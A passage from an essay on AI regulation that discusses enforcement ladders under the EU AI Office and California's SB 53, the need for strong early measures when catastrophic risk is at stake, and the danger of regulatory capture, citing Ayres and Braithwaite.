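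The enforcement ladder fails if steps are missing. The EU's AI Office has most of them, from informal talks to withdrawal of a model. Under SB 53 alone, California can seek fines but cannot suspend a model, so a leading developer has little to fear from refusing to comply. The most severe step can also be too harsh to use. If hospitals depend on a model, its developer may not believe a threat to withdraw it, and a regulator would do better to suspend one feature or block new customers.

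Gradual escalation also depends on the regulator having another chance to act. It can count on one when a safety report is late, but not when a model could cause a catastrophe or its developer is about to publish the weights. In those cases, the regulator has to be able to start with one of its strongest measures.

The close contact that lets regulators persuade companies can also lead to capture. Officials who meet a company's staff every week may come to see its problems as their own, and some will hope for a job there. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the power to bring cases when the regulator will not. American AI law mostly lacks these provisions, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 but could not sue.
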